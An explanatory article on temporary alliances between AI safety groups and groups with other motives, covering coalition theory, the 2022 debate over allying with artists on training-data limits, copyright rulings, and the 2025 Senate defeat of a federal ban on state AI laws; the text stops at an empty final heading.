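# Temporary alliances between AI safety groups and groups with different motives

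## What a temporary alliance is and who the possible partners are

A temporary alliance is cooperation on one political demand between groups that have different reasons and longer-term aims, and that expect to stop cooperating once the demand is won, lost or made pointless by events. In the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), the question of whether to form one comes up most often for AI safety groups, which are organisations whose main motive is to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction. Many of them want companies to slow or pause development of the most capable systems, known as frontier AI. Unions, artists, parents, people who live near data centers, religious conservatives and critics of large technology companies often want to slow the same companies down, for reasons that have little to do with extinction. AI safety groups therefore have to decide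 whether to work with them, what damage to expect if the cooperation fails, and how much effort to spend on maintaining it.

### Why AI safety groups look for allies

The case for slowing down is that companies are trying to build AI more capable than people at nearly everything, and nobody yet has a reliable method for making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. A system that pursued other goals and was better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering might take control, and its makers might not get a second attempt. Going more slowly would give researchers time to find a method and governments time to write rules.

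These worries developed close to the industry. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces them to the Extropians, a mid-1990s mailing list whose members were mostly eager for advanced technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known voice of the extinction argument, became prominent there as a teenager, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was on the same list. This closeness still hurts AI safety groups. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that some opponents of AI dismiss warnings of extinction as part of an industry hype campaign.

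Anyone who wants to slow frontier AI will soon consider restricting computing power. Ideas cross borders easily and researchers change employers, but frontier compute (the chips, data centers and power that companies use to train and run the most capable models) is physical, expensive and hard to hide. A handful of firms make the best chips. A large data center needs land, a building permit and as much electricity as a city, and some authority can refuse each of these. Restrictions on compute have limits, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips and a developer turned away by one town can build somewhere else. Understanding AI describes a developer that withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar one a hundred miles north.

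AI safety groups lack people. For years they focused on technical research and persuading elites, which the journalist Alys Key called "an inside game." The largest AI safety protest in US history, in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, drew about 200 people; earlier ones had drawn closer to 25. By contrast, in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents, hundreds attended one planning meeting in September 2025 to oppose a single data center, and more than a hundred of them spoke. An NBC survey found that 46% of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26% had a positive one. Many people are therefore unhappy about AI, but most of them did not get that view from AI safety groups.

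### What makes an alliance temporary

A temporary alliance needs at least some coordination, such as a joint letter, a shared platform at a march, or an understanding not to attack each other until a vote is over. Two groups that merely want the same thing don't meet this standard. A union and a landowner, for example, can both object to a data center without communicating. A long-term coalition also leaves the organisations separate, but it rests on common values. Weible and Henry, in *Advocacy Coalitions*, describe the standard picture of one as a diverse set of actors with similar beliefs who coordinate over extended periods. A merger goes much further, since the groups pool their money, staff and leadership and afterwards take one position on everything.

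The standard example of opposite motives behind one rule comes from economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states and towns made bars and liquor stores close on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut down their competition on Sundays. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups, because the moral message gives politicians a reason they can state in public, and the interested party supplies money and political work.

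Yandle also pointed out that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They would never have backed a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they wanted less competition but the same demand. His real-world example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this, as did eastern producers of high-sulfur coal. The requirement took away the advantage of their western rivals, whose coal was cleaner. In some cases air quality suffered. For AI safety groups, the equivalent would be a rule that moves a data center out of one county, which satisfies the neighbors but doesn't reduce the total amount of frontier compute.

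The comparison with Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists fits AI politics only in part. His two parties never have to speak to each other, so strictly speaking they only share a goal. Their arrangement also lasts, because the bootlegger earns more every Sunday and has no reason to leave, whereas a group that helps defeat a bill benefits once. And most of the possible partners for AI safety groups are sincere, as the Baptists were, even if their concerns are different, such as parents who fear what a chatbot will tell their child.

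For why alliances between sincere people come apart, the more useful theory is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. As Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, set it out, people in politics hold beliefs at three levels:

- Deep core beliefs are basic values, for instance that the survival of future generations matters enormously, or that workers deserve a say over their working lives.
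- Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field. An AI safety group may hold that no company should build a system it cannot control, and a union that no employer should use AI to replace its staff.
- Secondary beliefs concern particular measures. Both groups might think that a state should stop approving data centers until it has passed an AI law.

In this framework, an advocacy coalition is a group of actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to a nontrivial degree. Members of a temporary alliance share only beliefs at the third level, the secondary beliefs. One of Sabatier's hypotheses is that people give up secondary beliefs before they admit a weakness in their policy core, which would make the shared demand the easiest thing for any member to drop. For example, if the company offers the union a guarantee of jobs, the union has what it wanted and its interest in data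 center permits fades. The AI safety group still has as much reason to pursue the demand, but it has lost its partner.

*Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy & Politics, 2026) summarises an article in which Pechmann and Hinkel add the bootlegger's self-interest to this scheme. Alongside beliefs about the long-term good of society, they include "material beliefs", which are directed at short-term benefits for one's own group. The addition suits unions well, because their members have both a view about AI and a wage to protect.

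In *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025) assume, without testing it, that "coalitions of convenience" are likely to be short-lived. They did test who works with whom on climate policy in nine countries. The more a country's institutions let a bare majority govern alone, the more its political actors kept to like-minded partners. This suggests that political actors in such countries are less used to working with groups whose beliefs differ from their own, although the United States, with its strong federalism, does not fit the type neatly.

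An older study fits the theory less well. *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process* (Zafonte and Sabatier, 2004) analysed 26 years of organisations' testimony on car pollution in the United States. The coalitions held together fairly well through the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the 1980 elections, as the framework predicts, but Zafonte and Sabatier found little support for the idea that broad beliefs last longer than narrow ones. Weible and Nohrstedt also report mixed findings, with both loyalty and defection. A short life is therefore only a reasonable default assumption for a temporary alliance.

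A common enemy can hold the partners together for a while. Sabatier and his colleagues used the term "devil shift" for the tendency to exaggerate an opponent's power and malice, which in a bitter conflict makes staying out of a coalition look more dangerous than it is. The partnership is harder to sustain once the enemy loses. After the Senate rejected a 2025 proposal to stop US states regulating AI, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, said in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Kak added that the harder question was what they did want.

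### The word "safety"

Unlike the partners described so far, some allies don't know that they disagree. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance that holds together because its members understand a shared word or slogan differently. Over about ten years, Critch asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness" and got seventeen answers, from introspection to the sense of balance. More than 80% seemed surprised by the others' answers. The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, so the count is rough, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. The more meanings a word can have, the more people will agree that what it refers to matters. Such alliances last longer when nobody asks for a definition, because asking could split them.

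Critch lists "safety" among the words that may work this way but declines to argue the case. *AI Factions*, Kate Gage's guide to the camps in US AI politics, provides evidence for it. The guide finds that "safety" means extinction risk to AI safety groups, bias and discrimination to AI ethics researchers, and protecting children to Trump's supporters. To the technology investors on the right, it means large companies using regulation to shut out competitors.

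Some of that breadth was deliberate. In *Alignment and safety, part one*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal and one of the organisers of the San Francisco protest, recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. They wanted to make their concern respectable by associating it with ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger thinks this partly worked. Then researchers with no interest in extinction began to call themselves AI safety researchers, and those who were worried about it had to promote a narrower term, "existential safety". Later the Trump administration and technology interests linked the word "safety" to "wokeness" and used that link to dismiss concerns about both unemployment and extinction. Krueger thinks the overall damage is modest. Still, a broad term lets opponents attribute its least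 popular meaning to everyone who uses it.

A temporary alliance can avoid this by writing down what it demands without specifying the reasons. Its members may be tempted to leave the demand vague too. Michaël Trazzi, who led the organising of the San Francisco protest, asked for a pause on condition that all the other companies paused too, but didn't specify how it would work. Understanding AI says this vagueness helped bring in a larger crowd.

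### The factions

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, is the most recent map of possible partners. The institute's executive director updated it three days after the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. It sorts US AI politics into six camps, one of which is AI safety itself. Members of that camp believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading companies need binding rules now, and that the issue must belong to both parties. The camp is not united, as some members want to shut down frontier development while others work with or take money from Anthropic, one of the developers. The map is one organisation's judgement, and the possible common ground in the last column of the table below is partly inferred from the beliefs listed beside it.

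| Faction | What it believes | Where it could agree with AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI populists (mostly on the left) | The problem is who controls AI, more than the technology | A data center moratorium (a temporary halt on approving or building data centers); binding duties for large AI companies |
| MAGA populists (the part of Donald Trump's base that distrusts large technology companies and AI) | AI threatens workers, families and local communities and gives a small elite too much power | Limits on data center construction; protections for children; resistance to preemption (a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject) |
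| AI ethics | AI already does harm, including through bias and discrimination | Outside scrutiny of companies and their models |
| Pragmatists | Gage defines them by their work on the text of bills | Drafting rules that an agency can enforce |
| Tech Right | AI means abundance; regulation protects incumbents and helps China; one federal law should override the states | Very little, unless that federal law put real limits on frontier AI |

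AI populists look like the closest match. They also think about alliances instrumentally, so each side may see the other as a means to its own goals. According to Gage, they regard surveillance, deepfakes and job loss both as real harms and as "organizing gateways" to demands about wealth and power. Their main tactic is to push for a data center moratorium, though some populists think this is the wrong fight. The two sides' aims would predictably diverge if a public body took over the leading AI companies and kept building at the same speed. That would resolve much of the populist complaint but not the AI safety complaint.

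It is less clear what MAGA populists would sign and who could sign for them. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls their proposals sometimes vague, especially on labor, an issue that makes Republicans uneasy. Humans First, a campaign group, claims to represent the MAGA base, but Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites sources familiar with the administration who say the group has no access or influence in the White House. An alliance with such a group may bring voters or publicity without winning the president's support.

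Of the possible partners, AI ethics researchers have the most subject matter in common with AI safety groups, but they have also disagreed with them the longest. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training frontier systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism of the letter came from researchers working on AI's social risks, who thought it focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

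Several likely partners do not fit in any one camp, and an AI safety group that allies with "labor" or "child safety" is in practice taking a side in an existing dispute. Organized labor is divided. Gage notes that the building trades want the construction jobs that data centers bring, while actors and writers are fighting over consent and pay for training data. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. But Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on labor and technology, told Understanding AI that Senator Bernie Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Child-safety campaigners agree that companies should answer for harm but disagree about remedies. Some want age checks, which digital-rights groups see as an identity checkpoint on the internet.

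### Five questions for each case

Alliances this different need a common set of questions if one is to compare them.

1. What was the shared ask? An ask is the specific action that an alliance demands of a government or a company. "Vote against this clause" tells every member when the work is over, and "make AI safe" never does.
2. What did the AI safety side gain that it would not have gained alone? A partner with far more members might have won without any help, so a victory by itself settles little.
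3. Where did the alliance break or strain? It may end in a quarrel, or one partner may get what it wanted and go home. Some alliances end on schedule with nobody aggrieved.
4. What were the side effects? One is capture, in which a partner's aims displace the aim for which the groups formed the alliance. Another is lock-in, in which a poorly aimed rule stays in force because it is hard to replace; Yandle thought reform especially unlikely where Baptists and bootleggers vote together. A third is the radical flank effect, the change in support for a movement's moderates that its most extreme members cause, which can go in either direction.
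5. What did the upkeep cost? Upkeep is the staff time, money, concessions and reputation that a group spends on holding an alliance together. Few organisations publish a figure for it, so the answer usually has to come from what they gave up: a topic they stopped raising in public, say, or a speaker they agreed to share a stage with.

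## Artists and training data: the 2022 dispute over a shared slowdown

The first detailed public argument about such an alliance took place in December 2022, with artists as the possible partners. Early that month, AI-generated pictures began to appear on the homepage of ArtStation, a portfolio site for professional artists, many of whom work in film and video games. The image generators were trained on huge collections of pictures scraped from the web, including copyrighted ones, without the artists' permission. Users protested by posting a crossed-out "AI" logo, made by Alexander Nanitchkov according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*. Within a week they had uploaded it thousands of times, as Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reported. ArtStation's owner, Epic, replied that its guidelines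 did not prohibit AI tools.

Some artists also wanted to change the law. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists in the entertainment industry, asked for $270,000 in a GoFundMe appeal titled *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*. Of this, $187,500 would pay a full-time lobbyist in Washington for a year. The appeal raised $285,560. The association described itself as "not anti-tech". It wanted image, audio and film models to use only public-domain works or legally purchased stock, and it wanted companies to remove artists' work from existing models and pay artists who opted in. The appeal did not mention extinction. A company that bought its training data and paid its contributors could have met most of these demands and continued building larger models.

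### Grace's case for slowing down

In the same month, some people in AI safety were reconsidering the old assumption that trying to slow AI down was hopeless or improper. Katja Grace argued against it in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on December 22, 2022. Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, such as human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

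A common objection is that a country or company that slows down will lose a race. Grace answered with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building uses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten, so building is always the better choice. This changes if any building brings a 50% chance that both players lose everything. A player who builds alone then uses one unit and has an even chance of gaining or losing ten, so the expected result is −1, worse than the zero that both get if nobody builds. If the other player is building anyway, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, and mutual restraint can last. Grace stressed that the numbers are made up, but the game shows that a dangerous technology doesn't automatically produce a race that everyone must run.

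AI safety researchers had worried that campaigning for a slowdown would betray their friends at AI companies. Grace replied in the essay that plenty of people outside the AI safety community also have a stake in the matter and could act themselves. Grace also doubted that regulators need to understand AI well to slow it. When the aim is to hold back a broad area of activity, Grace wrote, "ignorant regulations do just fine at that every day". If that is right, the artists' reasons and the precision of their demands hardly matter.

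Grace illustrated the essay with pictures from Midjourney, one of the companies the artists' appeal accused of profiting from their work without consent. This small detail suggests how far apart the two groups were.

### Barnett's objection

Four days later, in the LessWrong post *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Matthew Barnett (2022) challenged the idea that almost any obstruction helps. Many people worried about AI write on LessWrong, an online forum. Barnett used "neo-luddites" to mean people who oppose AI because it threatens livelihoods, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Barnett sympathised with much of Grace's essay and saw little harm in telling artists "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason", but objected to promoting the artists' particular policies just because they seemed better than nothing.

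The argument starts from the premise that AI development has three main inputs: compute, data and better algorithms. A rule that blocks one leaves developers free to advance on the other two. Artists had a grievance about data, so they would try to restrict data, and any effect on potentially catastrophic systems would be a coincidence.

Barnett's next premise is that the kind of restriction affects the kind of AI developers build. When chips are scarce, developers look for methods that get more from each calculation, and when human writing and pictures are scarce, they look for methods that need less of them. The resulting systems may differ in how hard they are to align with the goals their makers intend. A limit on compute and a limit on data could therefore each delay AI by two years but leave the world in quite different positions. For this reason, Barnett cared less about the overall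 speed of AI than about "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies relative to the ones that make them safer.

The third premise is that rules built around copyright could lead to lock-in. Barnett also thought the rules might do active harm. If Congress let companies train commercial models only on permissively licensed data, such as public-domain works, a chatbot might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, because the newest available books would be roughly that old. More seriously, researchers who needed particular data to align a model might lose access to it.

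Barnett also mentioned an "overhang", though it was not the main reason for the warning. Suppose a copyright rule holds back training for five years while chips and algorithms keep improving. If a court then strikes down the rule, a developer can combine the previously restricted data with five years of other progress at once, and capabilities may jump faster than anyone can test them. A restriction that everyone expects to be temporary could therefore make the period after it ends more dangerous.

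Barnett made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away, in which case helping "vaguely friendly groups" to pass poorly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". With more time, Barnett argued, there would be other chances to regulate AI openly because of the risk of extinction, which Barnett thought people would naturally care about.

### The replies

The sharpest criticism in the comments came from a user called scasper, who thought that Barnett had attacked a position nobody held. Scasper distinguished adopting the artists' agenda from allying with them for a specific purpose. Lauro Langosco made the same distinction, saying that a successful alliance would look for interests that both groups share and push for those. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the case of the artists, because someone still has to name the shared demand. Langosco thought that strong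 limits on training data would slow AI first and affect alignment only in speculative ways, while Barnett thought the harm to alignment might be larger than the benefit.

scasper also proposed a better test. Nearly every restriction makes some alignment research harder, so the question is how much it slows that research compared with how much it slows risky development. Even a rule about image generators might pass the test, scasper argued, by reducing the income of companies that also build riskier systems and by creating precedents for other kinds of AI.

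Whether data limits would fail the test depends on what alignment researchers need. Quintin Pope sided with Barnett, arguing that language models learn human values mainly by imitating what people write, so a narrower range of writers would make the imitation less reliable and leave out many people's values. A user called Jsevillamol doubted that copyright would matter much for alignment, because the most useful data, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, was mostly not public anyway. Neither side had considered Jsevillamol's other point, that enforcing copyright could make it profitable to assemble large, well-organised datasets, which might give developers better training material than before.

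Jsevillamol wanted to judge policies one at a time instead of accepting or rejecting a whole movement. Of the measures the artists were likely to support, mandatory labels on AI-generated content seemed slightly good for safety, while an opt-in rule for training data and a rule denying copyright to AI-generated images could help or harm it. David Manheim objected that a general warning against "collaboration with the enemy" could restrict people who were already working with other groups, without making clear which projects to avoid. Barnett conceded that the warning was somewhat vague, but said that AI safety donors, for example, should not fund the artists' lobbyist. Manheim agreed with that example.

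Barnett and the user c.trout also disagreed about what artists wanted. c.trout had heard of no artist demanding a complete ban on copyrighted training data, only consent or payment, and thought Barnett's picture of a chatbot from the 1920s was far-fetched. The appeal supports both of them in part. It called for models trained on public-domain material, as Barnett feared, but it also allowed purchased images, and it mainly concerned pictures, sound and film rather than the text that language models learn from. These limits made the demand more reasonable but less useful to anyone hoping to slow frontier AI.

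### Kosoy's three thresholds

In a comment under Barnett's post, Vanessa Kosoy explained how a restriction on data or compute could help at one level and do harm at another. Kosoy asked how many resources a developer would need, by each of three routes, to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world fundamentally.

- Brute force: using methods like those of 2022, which Kosoy thought lacked some key ingredients. With enough data and compute, training might find the missing ingredients by itself, much as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it. The result would probably be unaligned, whatever its makers were aiming at.
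- Direct: knowing all the key algorithms and making no attempt at alignment. This needs the fewest resources.
- Aligned: knowing the algorithms and also building in whatever makes the system safe, which adds some cost.

Kosoy gave no figures, so suppose that brute force takes 100 units of resources, the aligned route 50 and the direct route 20. The table shows what a government would achieve by capping resources at different levels.

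| Cap | Routes still open | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | All three | Too loose: a developer can reach unaligned AI by brute force |
| 70 | Aligned and direct | Helpful: brute force is out of reach and a careful developer can still succeed |
| 30 | Direct only | Harmful: anyone who finds the algorithms can build unaligned AI, and nobody can afford the aligned kind |
| 10 | None | Buys time for as long as it lasts |

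A tighter cap is therefore not always safer. A government that starts with the lowest cap, 10, and gradually raises it to 70 also passes through the range between 20 and 50, where the cap is high enough to build unaligned AI but too low to build aligned AI. Raising the cap in one step would avoid that range, but it would release an overhang of the kind Barnett described.

The order of the thresholds also matters. Kosoy guessed that brute force has a higher threshold than the aligned route, but was not sure. If the aligned route needed 120 units and brute force 100, any cap high enough to allow aligned AI would also allow brute force.

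Kosoy's scheme bears on artists because limiting data can have a different effect from limiting compute. In a hypothetical example, brute force needs 100 units each of compute and data, the aligned route needs 30 of compute and 60 of data, and the direct route needs 20 of each. A cap of 50 on compute blocks brute force but leaves the aligned route open. The same cap on data blocks both and leaves only the direct route. Different numbers could reverse the result, and nobody knows the real ones. Kosoy called the overall conclusion uncertain but leaned towards the view that most restrictions on data and compute might do more good than harm. A copyright judge would set the limit according to what the owner of a picture is owed, so the limit could be helpful only by luck.

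### An attempt to build the alliance

In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who had helped found the training programme AI Safety Camp, tried to organise what the forum was debating. Ellen asked donors on Manifund, a site for funding such projects, to support lawsuits against AI companies. Ellen had talked with leaders of the Concept Art Association, the Authors Guild and a voice actors' association, among others, and had helped organise a meeting in Brussels on legal action. The plan was to sue first over "data piracy", then over unsafe uses of AI, and eventually over pollution from computing.

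The request gave a rare figure for the cost of maintaining such an alliance, $40,000 for six months of Ellen's time as coordinator, before any lawyer's fees. Ellen argued that suits over concrete harms would ease the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. A commenter, J C, was unconvinced, because taking companies to court seemed more likely to cause conflict than talking to them. J C also objected to paying for bridge-building by someone who regularly insulted the AI safety community on social media. Another commenter, Kerry Vaughan, offered Ellen $500 for having the courage to criticise that community. The strain therefore appeared first within the AI safety camp, without the artists' involvement.

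Ellen also warned that a badly prepared case could set a precedent that hurt later plaintiffs. Such a precedent could lock in protection for the companies, the opposite of the lock-in Barnett feared. In a later list of suits against OpenAI, which Ellen posted under the name Remmelt, most of the legal actions concerned data rights. One by Tony Trupia, for whom Ellen had also sought $40,000, had stalled.

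The artists' lobbying went ahead without AI safety money. By the association's own account, its lobbyist helped get a line about copyright into Senator Chuck Schumer's 2023 framework for AI policy, and its board member Karla Ortiz testified before a Senate subcommittee. The association's second appeal, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies- Year 2*, raised $41,930 towards a target of about $271,900, roughly 85% less than the first appeal raised. By July 2025 the association was co-sponsoring the AI Copyright Transparency Act, a California bill then before the state senate, according to Igelsrud (2025) in *ARTISTS HAVE A BILL IN CA (AB-412) & WE NEED YOUR HELP!!!*. As its name suggests, the bill was about transparency, a much smaller demand than requiring models to be trained only on public-domain or purchased works.

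### What copyright did to frontier training

The courts went further than the legislators, but their rulings did little to slow AI companies. The central issue in the United States is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that AI companies' use of books for training was fair use, although one said that such copying would often be illegal, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

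Anthropic made the largest payment, a $1.5 billion settlement with authors that a court approved in July 2026, and went on building frontier models. According to the Rio Times, the settled claims concerned pirated copies of books and were separate from the question of whether training was fair use. A company that obtains the same books lawfully can therefore train on them without this particular liability. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, calls the settlement a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material, which overstates how much it helps the authors' cause.

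On September 29, 2026, copyright holders won the first US appeal on AI training and fair use. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by using summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a rival search tool. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group that the Concept Art Association had joined, states his conclusion in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use.

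Both reactions concern what the case might lead to. The judges thought it was essentially an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reported, and they distinguished the tool from generative AI. ROSS was also far from the AI frontier. It was already bankrupt and its technology was "decidedly niche", according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025).

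In November 2025, a German court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics, holding that a model which contains its training data in reproducible form counts as a copy of that data. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* lists an appeal as pending. If higher courts agree, developers may have to license lyrics or stop their models from memorising them, but neither requirement would prevent a larger training run.

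There is no sign that copyright limited frontier training in the four years after the protest. It cost companies money and may have made them more careful about where they get their data. Companies rarely disclose what they leave out of a training set, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Barnett was right that the artists' strategy was poorly aimed at dangerous AI. The predictions about lock-in and damage to alignment research remain untested, as does Langosco's expectation of a slowdown, because the strict copyright regime they depended on never arrived; scasper had doubted that it would. Both sides of the 2022 dispute had argued mostly about what would happen if the artists won, and the artists were not close to winning.

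Barnett's exception looks more important now than it did then. Five years from his post is December 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Digg reported the same month that Shane Legg of DeepMind had provisionally put the chance of a minimal form of general AI before 2028 at 65%. If forecasts like these are right, the exception already applied when Barnett wrote it, and very powerful AI may now be only about a year away. By Barnett's reasoning, AI safety groups should be willing to accept clumsy rules from partners they only half agree with. But short timelines also rule out slow methods such as copyright litigation. Nearly four years passed between the ArtStation protest and the first appellate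 ruling on AI training, and that ruling left the question of generative AI open. Anyone who expects very powerful AI within two years therefore has little reason to choose copyright as the demand they share with allies.

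## The defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws, 2025–2026

The artists and AI safety researchers of 2022 never found a demand they shared. In the summer of 2025, a much wider range of groups agreed on a simple one, that the Senate should remove a clause from a budget bill. Republicans in Congress had added the clause, which would have stopped US states from regulating AI. The Senate removed it on July 1, about six weeks after the House passed the bill.

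### The ban and its opponents

The original ban would have stopped states from enforcing any AI law, old or new, for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed something similar in May 2024. A year later, the House included the ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Congress often overrides state laws when it passes a national one, as it did for trucking in 1994, but it had almost never overridden them without replacing them, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the ban would affect more than 200 state laws.

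AI safety groups had their own reason to oppose the ban, because the most serious American attempts to regulate frontier AI had come from the states. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, but in June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would require developers of powerful models to test them and assess their risks. Defeating the ban would keep such laws possible, but would not by itself slow any company down.

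The ban's supporters chose a budget bill because it can pass the Senate by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Under a Senate restriction called the Byrd Rule, everything in such a bill has to be mainly about the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore made the ban a condition of funding. States that wanted part of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws, and any state that took the money would also put at risk its share of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. This put the most pressure on rural, Republican states. Obsolete calculated that the broadband money was worth 22% of Montana's state budget but only 0.3% of New York's. Axios reported that the tactic backfired because opponents quickly publicised that the whole $42 billion was in danger.

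Few of these opponents were thinking about extinction. State officials objected to losing their powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties warned that laws against AI-generated explicit images and deceptive deepfakes would become useless. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported Trump's bill but not its ban on state AI laws. Texas had just passed a law to protect children from some uses of AI, and state senator Angela Paxton pointed out that the state's legislature couldn't act again for two years (Woolf, *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*).

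Child-safety campaigner Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, wrote to senators that the ban would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Nashville's music industry wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. The president of the Teamsters union called the ban "a disaster for communities and working people", according to The Dallas Express, and the dockworkers' union feared that it would block laws protecting workers from automation. MAGA populists called the ban "AI amnesty" for companies they considered hostile to conservatives.

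Several AI safety groups campaigned against the ban, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Much of the opposition was coordinated. Demand Progress, which works on technology policy, organised more than 140 civil society groups against the ban. The MAGA populists mostly ran their own campaign, through their own media and contacts, so their part in the victory only loosely fits the definition of a temporary alliance.

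### From Sunday evening to Tuesday morning

Removing the ban required an amendment with 51 votes. The Democrats had 47, so they needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were already on their side, and the loudest Republican critic was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, so Cruz tried to win her back. On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety and on artists' rights to their own voice and likeness. The table shows what happened next, based mostly on Nguyen's reconstruction for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

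| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 9:55 pm | The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) publishes an analysis arguing that the exemptions probably don't work |
| Monday, 8 am | Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump's circle, phones Steve Bannon and asks for the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*, to attack the compromise |
| Monday, daytime | Listeners call their senators; Davis later counts 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people. Bannon phones Blackburn and promises support. Advocacy groups send LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders |
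| 2 pm | Technology lobbyists hear that Blackburn may try to remove the ban entirely |
| 6 pm | Bannon announces on air that Blackburn has abandoned the deal; a Republican aide denies it |
| 8 pm | Blackburn confirms it, calling the provision "not acceptable" |
| 9 pm | Blackburn files an amendment to remove the ban, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor |
| By about 10 pm | Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, joins them, which probably provides the fourth vote |
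| Tuesday, 1–3 am | The ban's supporters wait for Trump to endorse the compromise publicly, but no statement comes |
| After 4 am | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the ban |

Much of this account comes from Bannon and Davis, who had an interest in taking credit. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded the senator, but Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told The Verge that events had "basically" gone the way the two men described, although his organisation had also lobbied against the ban. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Blackburn as saying that there were "problems with the language". That explanation is compatible with pressure from Bannon, but it also suggests that the lawyers may have influenced her.

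The 99–1 result makes the victory look much larger than it was. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the ban, said that the real contest had been "really close" and that Republican leaders arranged the final vote to reunite their party once they knew they had lost. Chilson had an interest in playing down the defeat, but Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who had opposed the ban, accepted this explanation in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*. It would also explain why Cruz voted against his own proposal. The only vote to keep the ban came from Thom Tillis, who had hardly been involved. A win by one or two votes is therefore a better measure than 99–1 of what such an alliance can achieve.

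### How much AI safety groups contributed

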